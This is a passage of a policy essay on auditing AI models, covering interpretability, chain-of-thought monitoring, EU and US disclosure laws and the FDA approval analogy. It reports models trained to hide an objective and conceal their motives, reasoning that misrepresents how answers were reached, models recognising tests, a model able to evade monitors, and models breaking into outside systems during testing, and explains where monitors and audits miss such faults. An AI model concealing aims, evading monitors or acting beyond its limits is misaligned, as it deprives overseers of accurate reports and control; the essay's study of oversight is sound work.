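The replacement model doesn't fully match the original, so the researchers add a correction wherever the two differ, and nobody can interpret the corrections. The graph also cannot explain attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words in a text, because it takes the model's attention as given. If a bank used a language model to read loan applications, a graph might show what the model did with an applicant's postcode without showing why it had attended to the postcode.

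The work is also slow. When the method succeeds, a trained researcher usually has the overall picture for one prompt within an hour or two, and checking it takes longer. At that rate, one person would need more than five years to trace ten thousand loan applications. An auditor with black-box access could submit the same applications in an afternoon and learn how often the postcode changed the result, while the researcher would learn how it did so in a few cases.

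Lindsey and colleagues are optimistic about using such methods in safety audits but warn against exaggerating how ready the methods are. They write that there is a very significant likelihood that the present method would miss the computation that matters for safety.

### A model with a hidden objective

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to audit models for secret loyalties. An experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), which Lindsey and colleagues summarise, comes close to testing whether such an audit could succeed.

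Developers often use a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, to guide training. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed supposed biases of reward models. According to the list, reward models preferred recipes that contained chocolate, for example, and poems that ended with a verse about the poem itself. The researchers then trained the model to act on some of these biases. It began to act on the others as well, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than just a few habits. They also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so it did not reveal its motives when people asked.

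Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model with 10 million features for this model. In ordinary text, one feature was active almost only at mentions of the invented study or its biases. They then formatted 100 short questions and statements as conversations with an assistant, and the feature was active in all of them, whatever the subject. Without that format, it was active in only one of the 100. The model represented the biases internally whenever it was playing the assistant.

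They next suppressed this feature and several related ones to see whether the odd behaviour would stop.

| User's request | Odd behaviour | Before suppression | After suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-line poem | Adds a rhyme about the poem | about 48% | about 12% |
| The top law schools | Tells the user to call the emergency number 911 to report crimes | 42% | 6% |
| The top law schools | Tells the user to vote | 56% | 0% |
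| The best soup ingredient, in one word | Answers "chocolate" | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

The figures for law schools come from only 50 samples each, but the drops are large. In the soup example, most of the push towards chocolate came from features for herbs and other ingredients, so training had also given the model a tendency to recommend chocolate that didn't depend on the hidden aim.

Amodei's essay briefly describes what appears to be the blind audit that Marks and colleagues ran. One group deliberately put a fault into a model, and several other teams had to work out what it was. More than one team succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. Amodei doesn't say how many teams failed or what access each team had, so his account doesn't show whether the tools were necessary or only helpful.

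The tracing results are more informative about access. Questioning the model would have achieved little, because it had been trained to conceal its aim. An inspector with black-box access could still have noticed odd behavior, such as advice to call 911 under a list of law schools. She would have found it harder to see that the odd behavior in the poem, law school and soup examples shared a cause. Lindsey and colleagues could see this because they had the model's parameters and could suppress the same group of features in each case.

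The researchers also relied on their knowledge of the training documents, recognising the central feature because they knew about the invented study. An inspector who had the parameters but didn't know about the study might have found a feature that was active in every conversation without being able to tell what it represented. Casper and colleagues' outside-the-box access includes training data, so it would have let her identify the feature.

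None of this shows how well an inspector would do with a commercial model. The teams in the audit knew there was something to find, so they could keep looking. An inspector would not know whether the model had a fault, and so would not know when to stop. If she found nothing in a week, the model might be sound or she might have looked in the wrong place. If she found a feature that seemed sinister, it might be harmless. A better test would give the teams a mixture of faulty and sound models without telling them which were which, and count false alarms as well as misses.

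The planted aim was also unusually visible, because its features were active in every conversation. A search through everyday conversations could easily miss a loyalty that appeared only rarely.

### Words that the model has not written

A newer method, the Jacobian lens, takes much less work for each prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced the lens, which turns a model's internal activity at any point into a list of words the model is disposed to say, now or later, even if it never says them.

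At each layer, the activity for a given word is a long list of numbers, which we can call h. If h changes slightly, the activity in the model's final layer changes too, and calculus gives the rate of change for every pair of numbers. A table of such rates is called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues calculated these tables for a thousand prompts and averaged them to get a single table, J, for each layer. The model already has a fixed table, U, that converts its final activity into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Leaving aside some rescaling, the lens is then

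word scores = U × J × h

and the researchers read off the words with the highest scores.

The averaging separates what a pattern of activity generally means from how the model uses it in one prompt. If a pattern raises the score of "error" by about 3 in most contexts, its average effect is about 3, and "error" appears in the list. Another pattern might raise the score of "Tuesday" by 9 in a single prompt, where the user has made that word a code word, and have no effect in the other 999. "Tuesday" does not appear in the list because the average effect is only 0.009.

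Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model, to count to five and introspect deeply. It only counted to five, but as it did so the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the request nor the answer, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". In other examples, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in a piece of code or had flagged suspicious search results as an attempt to plant instructions.

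The safety-test results matter most to an inspector. In these tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation", and sometimes "fake" and "fictional", when the model's output contained no such reasoning. The words "fake" and "fictional" suggest that the model had recognised that it was being tested. When the researchers removed the activity behind those words, previously absent harmful behaviour sometimes emerged. They also tried the lens on two models trained to misbehave. It showed "reward" and "bias" for one that pleased biased reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" for one disposed to write malicious code.

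The lens takes its labels from the model's own vocabulary, so an inspector could read "bias" without having seen the training documents, as the earlier experiment required. She would still need the model's parameters to calculate the lens. She would also need to interpret the words, because "trick" might appear when a model is planning to deceive somebody or when it has detected that somebody is trying to deceive it. One way to tell is to remove the corresponding activity and see what changes, as Gurnee and colleagues did.

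The lens shows only part of what happens inside the model. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers, and its basic form misses concepts that need more than one of the model's vocabulary units. Gurnee and colleagues also find that most of the model's features lie outside the set of representations that the lens picks out. The model can still write fluently and draw many routine inferences when that set is suppressed, though it struggles with complex reasoning. The lens might well reveal a deliberate scheme but miss an automatic bias against a certain postcode, because the model could apply the bias without representing it in a form that it is ready to put into words.

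Outsiders can try the method on open models, whose parameters anybody can download. Hugging Face's explanatory article *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one such model. Outsiders can't do the same with Claude unless Anthropic gives them access.

### The model's written working

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, offers a second and much easier way to look for problems. A person can read it, and a developer can have another model read all of it and flag anything suspicious. In mid-2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several of his colleagues helped write a paper that called this a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo.

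The written working can mislead in the same way as Claude's account of its addition. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem whose last step was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model could not calculate this cosine, and the researchers told it that the user had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. Claude's working gave the cosine as 0.8, and the graph showed that the model had got this figure by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the working led to those instead. On an easier problem, which needed the square root of 64, Claude calculated 8 every time, whatever the user had suggested.

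The written working reflects the computation only some of the time, and its value depends on how often. OpenAI measured this for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, describes tests in which Astra performed a task and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. In some tests, OpenAI added a hint to the task and asked the monitor whether the hint had influenced Astra's answer. Some monitors saw only the written working, others saw only Astra's actions and final answers, and others saw everything. OpenAI scored the monitors on both the cases they correctly flagged and the cases they correctly cleared, because a monitor that flagged everything would catch every case but be useless.

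Monitors that could read a model's chain of thought did substantially better than those that could see only its actions. But they did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. This is mainly because Astra's chain of thought is shorter, more often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs, and is sometimes empty. Much of the gap disappears when Astra's chain of thought is long. It persists in a few tests, including a set of health questions in which information added by the testers changed Astra's answers, while its chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of that information.

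In the same report, monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra's final answers on those health questions acknowledged the added information more often. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse.

Astra can write out less of its reasoning because it can do more of it without writing. The British AI Security Institute tested it on competition mathematics without allowing any written working. Astra succeeded half the time on problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached that success rate on problems that take about 3.6 minutes. The institute cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result. It also found that Astra's written reasoning was more compressed than that of earlier models and contained more unclear phrases. OpenAI reports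 that Astra has more control over what its written reasoning reveals and can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to.

OpenAI released the model anyway, because its other tests indicated that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. This argument is reasonable but limited. When the company can see less of a model's reasoning, it has to rely more on the model's behaviour in tests, and Astra's chain of thought showed suspicion of being tested more often than its predecessor's did. OpenAI concludes in its *Safety overview* (2026) that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. The system card lists methods that monitor internal activity among the alternatives OpenAI is investigating.

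Changes in design could make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass the model's internal results through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more work before it writes anything. The safety experts in the article were more worried about the precedent than about Astra's own reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard. His argument has some merit, because a company that keeps its model's reasoning readable may give up some performance, and it has less reason to do so if its competitors don't.

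Outsiders also depend on the developer for access to a model's chain of thought. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra and could see its chain of thought for two of them. Apollo could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra with an older model. The AI Security Institute planned to monitor summaries of the reasoning during its cyber evaluations, but on long simulated tasks up to 80 percent of the summaries were missing.

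### How much a regulator could rely on internal evidence

Amodei hopes that interpretability will work like a medical scan. A developer would scan a model for a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive or seek power, then adjust its training and scan it again. He wants this mainly because a deceptive model would behave well when it mattered, which makes behaviour poor evidence of deception. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly on a reliable version within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the goal of detecting most model problems by 2027. He pointed to the speed of recent progress, since a year earlier nobody could identify millions of concepts in a model or trace how they led to an answer.

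He says that much remains to be found. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so the company had found perhaps 3 percent. He also worries that AI may advance too fast for interpretability to catch up. He acknowledges that Anthropic has a commercial interest in interpretability, because it hopes to sell models to industries that need explanations, such as mortgage lending, where the law can require them.

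Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind and helped to found the field, doubts that current lines of research will produce a highly reliable way to check the safety of superintelligent systems, whether through interpretability or anything else (*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, 2025). He still wants to invest in interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Researchers had turned to it because tests of behaviour are unreliable, but Nanda objects that interpretability does not meet the standard they applied to those tests either. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field probably dead because he sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

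The figures from Lindsey and colleagues support Nanda's view of the present. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models have a harmful hidden aim, and that a scan finds 25 of them and never raises a false alarm. The other 75 pass along with the 900 harmless models, so the risk that a model has such an aim falls only from 10 percent before the scan to 7.7 percent among those that pass. A scan that found 95 of the 100 would lower it to about half a percent. That would be very useful to a regulator, while the first scan would be of little use, so a regulator would need to know a scan's miss rate. Nobody has yet measured that rate for faults that weren't deliberately planted, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so directly.

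A scan that finds something is far more useful than one that doesn't, even if most scans find nothing. If an inspector identifies a suspicious feature, suppresses it and sees the harmful behaviour stop, a developer would find that evidence hard to dismiss. A regulator could also ask a narrower question by using probes, which are simple detectors that researchers train to recognise one particular thing in a model's internal activity. Nanda recommends them in his interview with 80,000 Hours, where he says that they are boring but they work. But somebody has to decide in advance what a probe should look for, and Lindsey and colleagues argue that coming up with the right suspicion is often the hardest part.

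Several weak methods can add up to a strong one if they fail in different cases. In the example above, a second method that caught half of the remaining 75 models would reduce the risk among those that passed both to about 4 percent. The Jacobian lens and the chain of thought may combine less well. The lens can reveal reasoning that the model leaves out of its written working, but it finds only what the model is ready to put into words, so both could miss a fault that never takes that form.

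Amodei and Nanda disagree much more about what interpretability will achieve than about what it can do now. Amodei does not want governments to require scans yet, because it is unclear what companies should have to do. He wants governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

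## What AI developers disclose, by choice and by law

As Amodei suggested, lawmakers have mostly required disclosure before requiring any particular method of inspection. The European Union and three American states have passed laws requiring developers of the most capable models to disclose information about them, though much of it goes to regulators rather than the public. Beyond what these laws require, developers decide what to publish. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured how much they disclose.

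### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The index covers companies that build foundation models, another name for general-purpose models. It has 100 indicators, each a question about what a company has made public, and a company earns one point for each indicator it satisfies. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 34 indicators on the resources that went into a model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its distribution and use. For example, one indicator is whether the company discloses how much data it trained the model on, and another is whether it discloses which outside organisations tested the model before release.

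Two researchers score each indicator independently. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4 percent of 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. The researchers then send each company its draft scores, and the company can correct mistakes or publish more information. In 2025 this step raised the average by almost ten points.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Who gathered the information |
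|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six |

The latest edition on the home page of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) dates from December 2025. IBM came first with 95 points, Writer second with 72 and AI21 Labs third with 66. All three sell mainly to other businesses. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. Musk's xAI and the image generator Midjourney came last with 14 each.

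Companies disclosed least about their training data, satisfying on average 15 percent of the indicators on its size, composition and availability. They satisfied about a quarter of the indicators on computing power and on how people use the model, and 69 percent of those on their rules for users. Every company published its terms of use.

The average fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but this doesn't show that companies became that much more secretive. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, and created the other 36 by revising, splitting or merging older ones, often making them stricter. A company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. The companies also differ between editions. In 2024 all 14 prepared their own reports, according to *The 2024 Foundation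 Model Transparency Index* (2024), and many used them to publish information for the first time. In 2025 only seven prepared their own.

Some companies did disclose less than before. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 and left all three out in 2025. Comparing single facts like these is more reliable than comparing the averages.

A company earns points on the index for publishing the results of its risk tests, whether good or bad, so a high score doesn't mean that its model is safe. It can also earn a point by stating that it doesn't know something, such as its energy use, and naming the cloud provider that does. This scoring is a reasonable measure of candour, but a company could score 100 and still be unable to explain why its model gave a particular answer.

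Wan and colleagues suggest several reasons why companies withhold information. Authors and publishers are suing developers over training data, so a list of sources could help the plaintiffs. Publishing risks could also expose a company to lawsuits from customers, and companies may keep their computing power secret because it is a competitive advantage. But IBM satisfied all 34 indicators on resources, while Midjourney and Mistral satisfied none, so Wan and colleagues conclude that company choice matters more than outside pressure.

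This conclusion is only partly convincing. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, a small fraction of what a leading model costs. Its business customers also want to know where the data came from, because they take on some of the legal risk when they build on the model. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business, but not that a developer at the frontier could do so with as little harm to its business. Wan and colleagues found that the developers of the models thought to use the most computing power disclosed the least about it.

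### What the EU requires, and who sees it

The EU's AI Act makes some disclosure compulsory. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four duties that have applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must document how they trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and give companies that build products on it enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. They must also adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Developers that release a model's parameters under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

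The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train a model, as developers of frontier models do. Article 55 additionally requires these developers to test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. They don't need the Commission's permission to release it.

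The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. It is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, while Meta did not. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a developer writes a framework explaining how it decides whether a risk is acceptable and, for each new model, a report that applies the framework.

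| Document | The public | The AI Office | Companies that build on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documentation | Not required | On request | Not required |
| Guide to the model's abilities and limits | Not required | On request | Yes |
| Safety framework and model report under the Code | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk | Yes | The public summary, if there is one |
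| Reports of serious incidents | Not required | Yes | Not required |

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, can see far more than the public. The public is entitled to little beyond the training summary, but that summary covers the topic on which companies scored worst in the index. The Code also encourages companies to consider publishing more of their documentation.

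Splitting the audience this way, as Cofone and Strandburg recommend, protects secrets, but most people must then trust the AI Office to read the documents and act on them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Between August 2025 and August 2026, developers had to obey the EU's AI Act, but the European Commission could not punish those that didn't. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also fine a developer €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and restrict or recall a model. The Commission says it prefers to begin with technical discussions and may use these powers if those are not enough.

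The European Commission first used its investigatory powers under the AI Act in late August, when it sent out two sets of requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published training summaries and had not joined the informal discussions. Some of these companies may not have broken the law, because the Act gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

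Anyone can check whether a company has published a summary, but safety duties are harder to enforce. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The AI Office judged that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews.

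On 6 November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). OpenAI's own monitoring results for Astra are the kind of evidence the Commission would need.

The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

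*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. No court has decided the question. The Act exempts some research carried out before a product reaches the market, and the models were under test when they broke out. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. Reading the Act to cover the incidents suits its purpose better, because a model that attacks a company during a test does the same damage as one that attacks after release.

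The Commission also needs people who can check what developers tell it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission is building secure facilities where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

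### Three American states

While Congress debates federal bills, California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers of frontier models will operate in all three states.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
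|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Must publish | Safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, and information from audits |
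| Must report serious incidents within | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

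The state laws require developers to publish more information about safety than the EU does. A large developer must publish its framework, whereas under the EU's Code it may only have to publish a summary. But the states' penalties are much smaller. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, while the EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million.

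Laws in California and Illinois also cover models that a developer uses internally. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) explains that large developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use. These summaries give regulators some information about systems that outsiders cannot test.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit, which developers must commission every year. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to give outsiders four weeks to test each new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, but gives them only four days. In California, the public can read the promise, and the developer must disclose how far outsiders took part in its assessments, but it could do so without mentioning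 the four days. An employee might reveal the shortened testing, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. In Illinois, an auditor could compare the framework with the testers' contract and access records.

The audit still has two weaknesses. The developer writes the framework, so an auditor may have little to object to if the developer promised only four days. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again the following year.

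California legislators have considered who should check AI developers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 proposed that the Attorney General license private organisations to certify developers, who could then use the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over harm caused by a model. This would give developers a reason to seek an outside check, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, a bill from the same session, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would make bad auditors easier to identify, but developers could still pay for their own audits.

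The state safety laws would not help the applicant whom the bank refused. California's, for example, is aimed at catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. In Europe, she could use data protection law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that such a customer has a right to an explanation of how the system used her data to reach its result. She must be able to understand the explanation, so a complicated formula isn't enough, but it may be enough to tell her how different data about her would have changed the result. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or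 court, which decides how much she may see. The bank could therefore meet this standard with a model that nobody fully understands, by finding out that a different postcode would have led to an approval and telling her so.

### What disclosure can and cannot expose

One aim of disclosure is to let outsiders see which tests a developer has left out, and the index shows that this can work. Only four of the 13 companies tested their flagship model's risks before release and published the results at launch. Only three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked.

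None of the 13 disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data. The British AI Security Institute had this worry about Astra's mathematics results. A law could require developers to measure and report the overlap, which they can do without understanding how the model works.

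Disclosure can also expose broken promises. Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including one to protect their models' parameters from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were doing this. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their protections, and Wan and colleagues say that some did so because of the index. Public comparison can therefore lead companies to publish more, even without a legal penalty. But a company can describe its protections without showing that they would prevent theft.

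Developers can report only the incidents they know about. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, said in Lisbon in November that AI companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The Commission had received incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic but lacked an overall picture and learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The threat of a fine might persuade a company to report an incident it would rather hide, but not one it hasn't noticed. A duty to monitor models might lead companies to find and report those incidents too.

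The same limit applies to faults inside a model. If Marks and colleagues had given their model its hidden aim by accident and never looked for it, they could honestly have reported that they knew of no such aim. A regulator reading their documents would have learned which tests they ran, but not that the tests missed the aim.

Disclosure works only if somebody uses the information. A company that builds products on a model can compare suppliers and reject one that won't say where its data came from. But someone who uses a chatbot at home is unlikely to read a 200-page safety report. Public documents help that person mainly when journalists, researchers or regulators read them and can act on what they find.

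### Trade secrets, security and paperwork

Developers worry that disclosure helps competitors. A precise account of how a company selected its training data could save a rival months of experiments. The EU requires the authorities to keep trade secrets confidential for this reason. Many useful facts, such as whether a company tested its safeguards, wouldn't help a rival much. Publishing detailed training methods is riskier, and there is a good case for showing those only to a regulator.

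Security is a better reason for secrecy in some cases than in others. Detailed results from a test of whether a model can help make a weapon could help someone make one. But companies also cite security when they withhold less sensitive information. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google cite it to justify secrecy on other subjects, yet both earned the point for the indicator on protections against theft without having to describe those protections in full. Requiring companies to disclose which protections they have, while leaving the exact design to confidential inspection, seems to carry little risk.

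The complaint about paperwork also has some merit. One company told the index's researchers that its team was too busy to prepare a report. But the seven companies that prepared one had four weeks, or up to six on request, and the work was manageable even for AI21 Labs and Writer, which are much smaller than Google. The three states have also reduced duplication by copying much of each other's laws, and their revenue threshold exempts small companies from the main duties.

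A more worrying possibility is that a company might put its effort into documents instead of safety. Companies gained almost ten points after seeing their draft scores, mostly by clarifying, correcting or adding to their disclosures, while their models stayed the same. This is fine for an index, which is meant to get information published, but a safety law has to achieve more. Illinois's audits are a partial answer, because an auditor can check whether a company did what it wrote down. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as part of a broader shift from relying on developers' own reports to checking them independently.

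### Legal protection for independent researchers

Outsiders can sometimes find problems a developer has missed, but they may take a legal risk by looking. Companies' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A researcher testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison has to try to get the explanation, which may break those terms. The company could close her account, ending the research, or threaten to sue her. Even if it does neither, the risk may lead her to study something else.

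In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers adopt a "safe harbor", a promise not to sue, or close the accounts of, researchers who test a model in good faith. Wan and colleagues included whether a company discloses its policy on such lawsuits among the index's 100 indicators. Five of the 13 companies say they offer outside researchers free credits to use their models. Credits reduce researchers' costs, but a company can choose who gets them and may prefer researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it.

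AI developers worried that criminals would pose as researchers could set conditions like those software companies use, and require researchers to register before they try anything dangerous. Software companies have dealt with a similar problem for years, because a person looking for security flaws behaves much like an attacker until she reports what she has found. Many companies promise not to sue people who follow published rules, such as reporting a flaw privately before making it public and not touching other people's data. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to use the main federal law on computer hacking to charge security researchers who act in good faith.

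A company's promise protects researchers less than a law would, because the company can withdraw it or interpret good faith narrowly after an embarrassing discovery. Legislators could make the protection binding, as the Digital Services Act partly does by giving researchers a right to data from the largest platforms. The benefit would be large compared with the burden on the developer, which would not have to reveal its parameters or prepare any documents. Protected researchers would still have only black-box access, and in most cases they could start only after the developer had released the model publicly.

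## Drug approval and what trials show without an explanation

Under a disclosure law, a developer that never looked for a fault can truthfully report that it knows of none and release its model. The rule for medicines is stricter. A company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it in the United States, and the FDA can refuse approval. People who want AI models to need similar approval before release often cite this system, partly because the FDA approves drugs whose workings nobody can explain.

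### How approval began

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that patients had safely taken as tablets and powder for streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments of it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, reports that the elixir killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats, and that a few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger.

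No law required those tests. FDA inspectors and local officials recovered nearly 98 percent of the elixir, but the agency could legally seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no power to act. The following year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

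The 1938 Act still allowed a company to start selling a drug if the FDA did nothing for 60 days, according to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. This mattered when a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in other countries gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer in charge, thought the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more. By late 1961, thalidomide was known to cause severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application, according to Global Health NOW. The drug caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

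Kelsey's refusal did not protect everyone in the United States. The rule covered only sales, so the company had already been able to give thalidomide to 1,200 doctors without the FDA's knowledge, and about 20,000 patients took it in what amounted to an unregulated trial. The FDA links the drug to 17 American births of deformed infants.

In 1962 Congress unanimously passed amendments that ended the 60-day default, so companies had to wait for approval before selling a drug. Companies also had to prove that a drug was effective, using well-controlled studies on people who had consented, and report serious side effects after approval. The effectiveness rule would not have stopped thalidomide, which did work as a sedative. The rule came more from the efforts of Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been holding hearings since 1959 because he believed that patients were paying too much for drugs and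 were being misled by extravagant advertising.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A developer tests a candidate drug in the laboratory and on animals, then needs the FDA's agreement to test it on people. This requirement closes part of the gap that thalidomide exposed. The agency has 30 days to review the trial plan and can halt a trial that would put volunteers at unreasonable risk. Trials then run in three phases. The figures in the table come from the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to the process.

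| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 to 100, often healthy | Up to several hundred patients | 300 to 3,000 patients |
| Length | Several months | Several months to 2 years | 1 to 4 years |
| Main purpose | Find a tolerable dose | Study side effects and look for early signs of benefit | Show whether the drug helps, and detect less common harms |
| Share of drugs that go on | About 70% | About 33% | About 25 to 30% |

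Multiplying the three shares suggests that 6 or 7 percent of the drugs that enter phase 1 succeed. This agrees with Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024), which puts the figure at 6.7 percent for 2014 to 2023. The split between phases is less certain than the total, because other analyses find that half or more of drugs pass phase 3. High failure rates are not new. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, collected studies going back to 1963 and found that between about 80 and 91 percent of candidates had failed. Several of these researchers belong to groups that oppose animal testing, so they have a reason to stress how poorly animal tests predict results in people, but the failure rates they report are close to the industry's own.

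A successful drug takes an average of 10.5 years to get from phase 1 to approval, according to the trade association BIO (2021). The company submits its results, and the FDA decides whether to allow the drug on the market. After approval, the agency keeps collecting reports of problems and can add warnings, because nobody can have complete information about a drug's safety when it is approved, as FDA's *Step 5* acknowledges.

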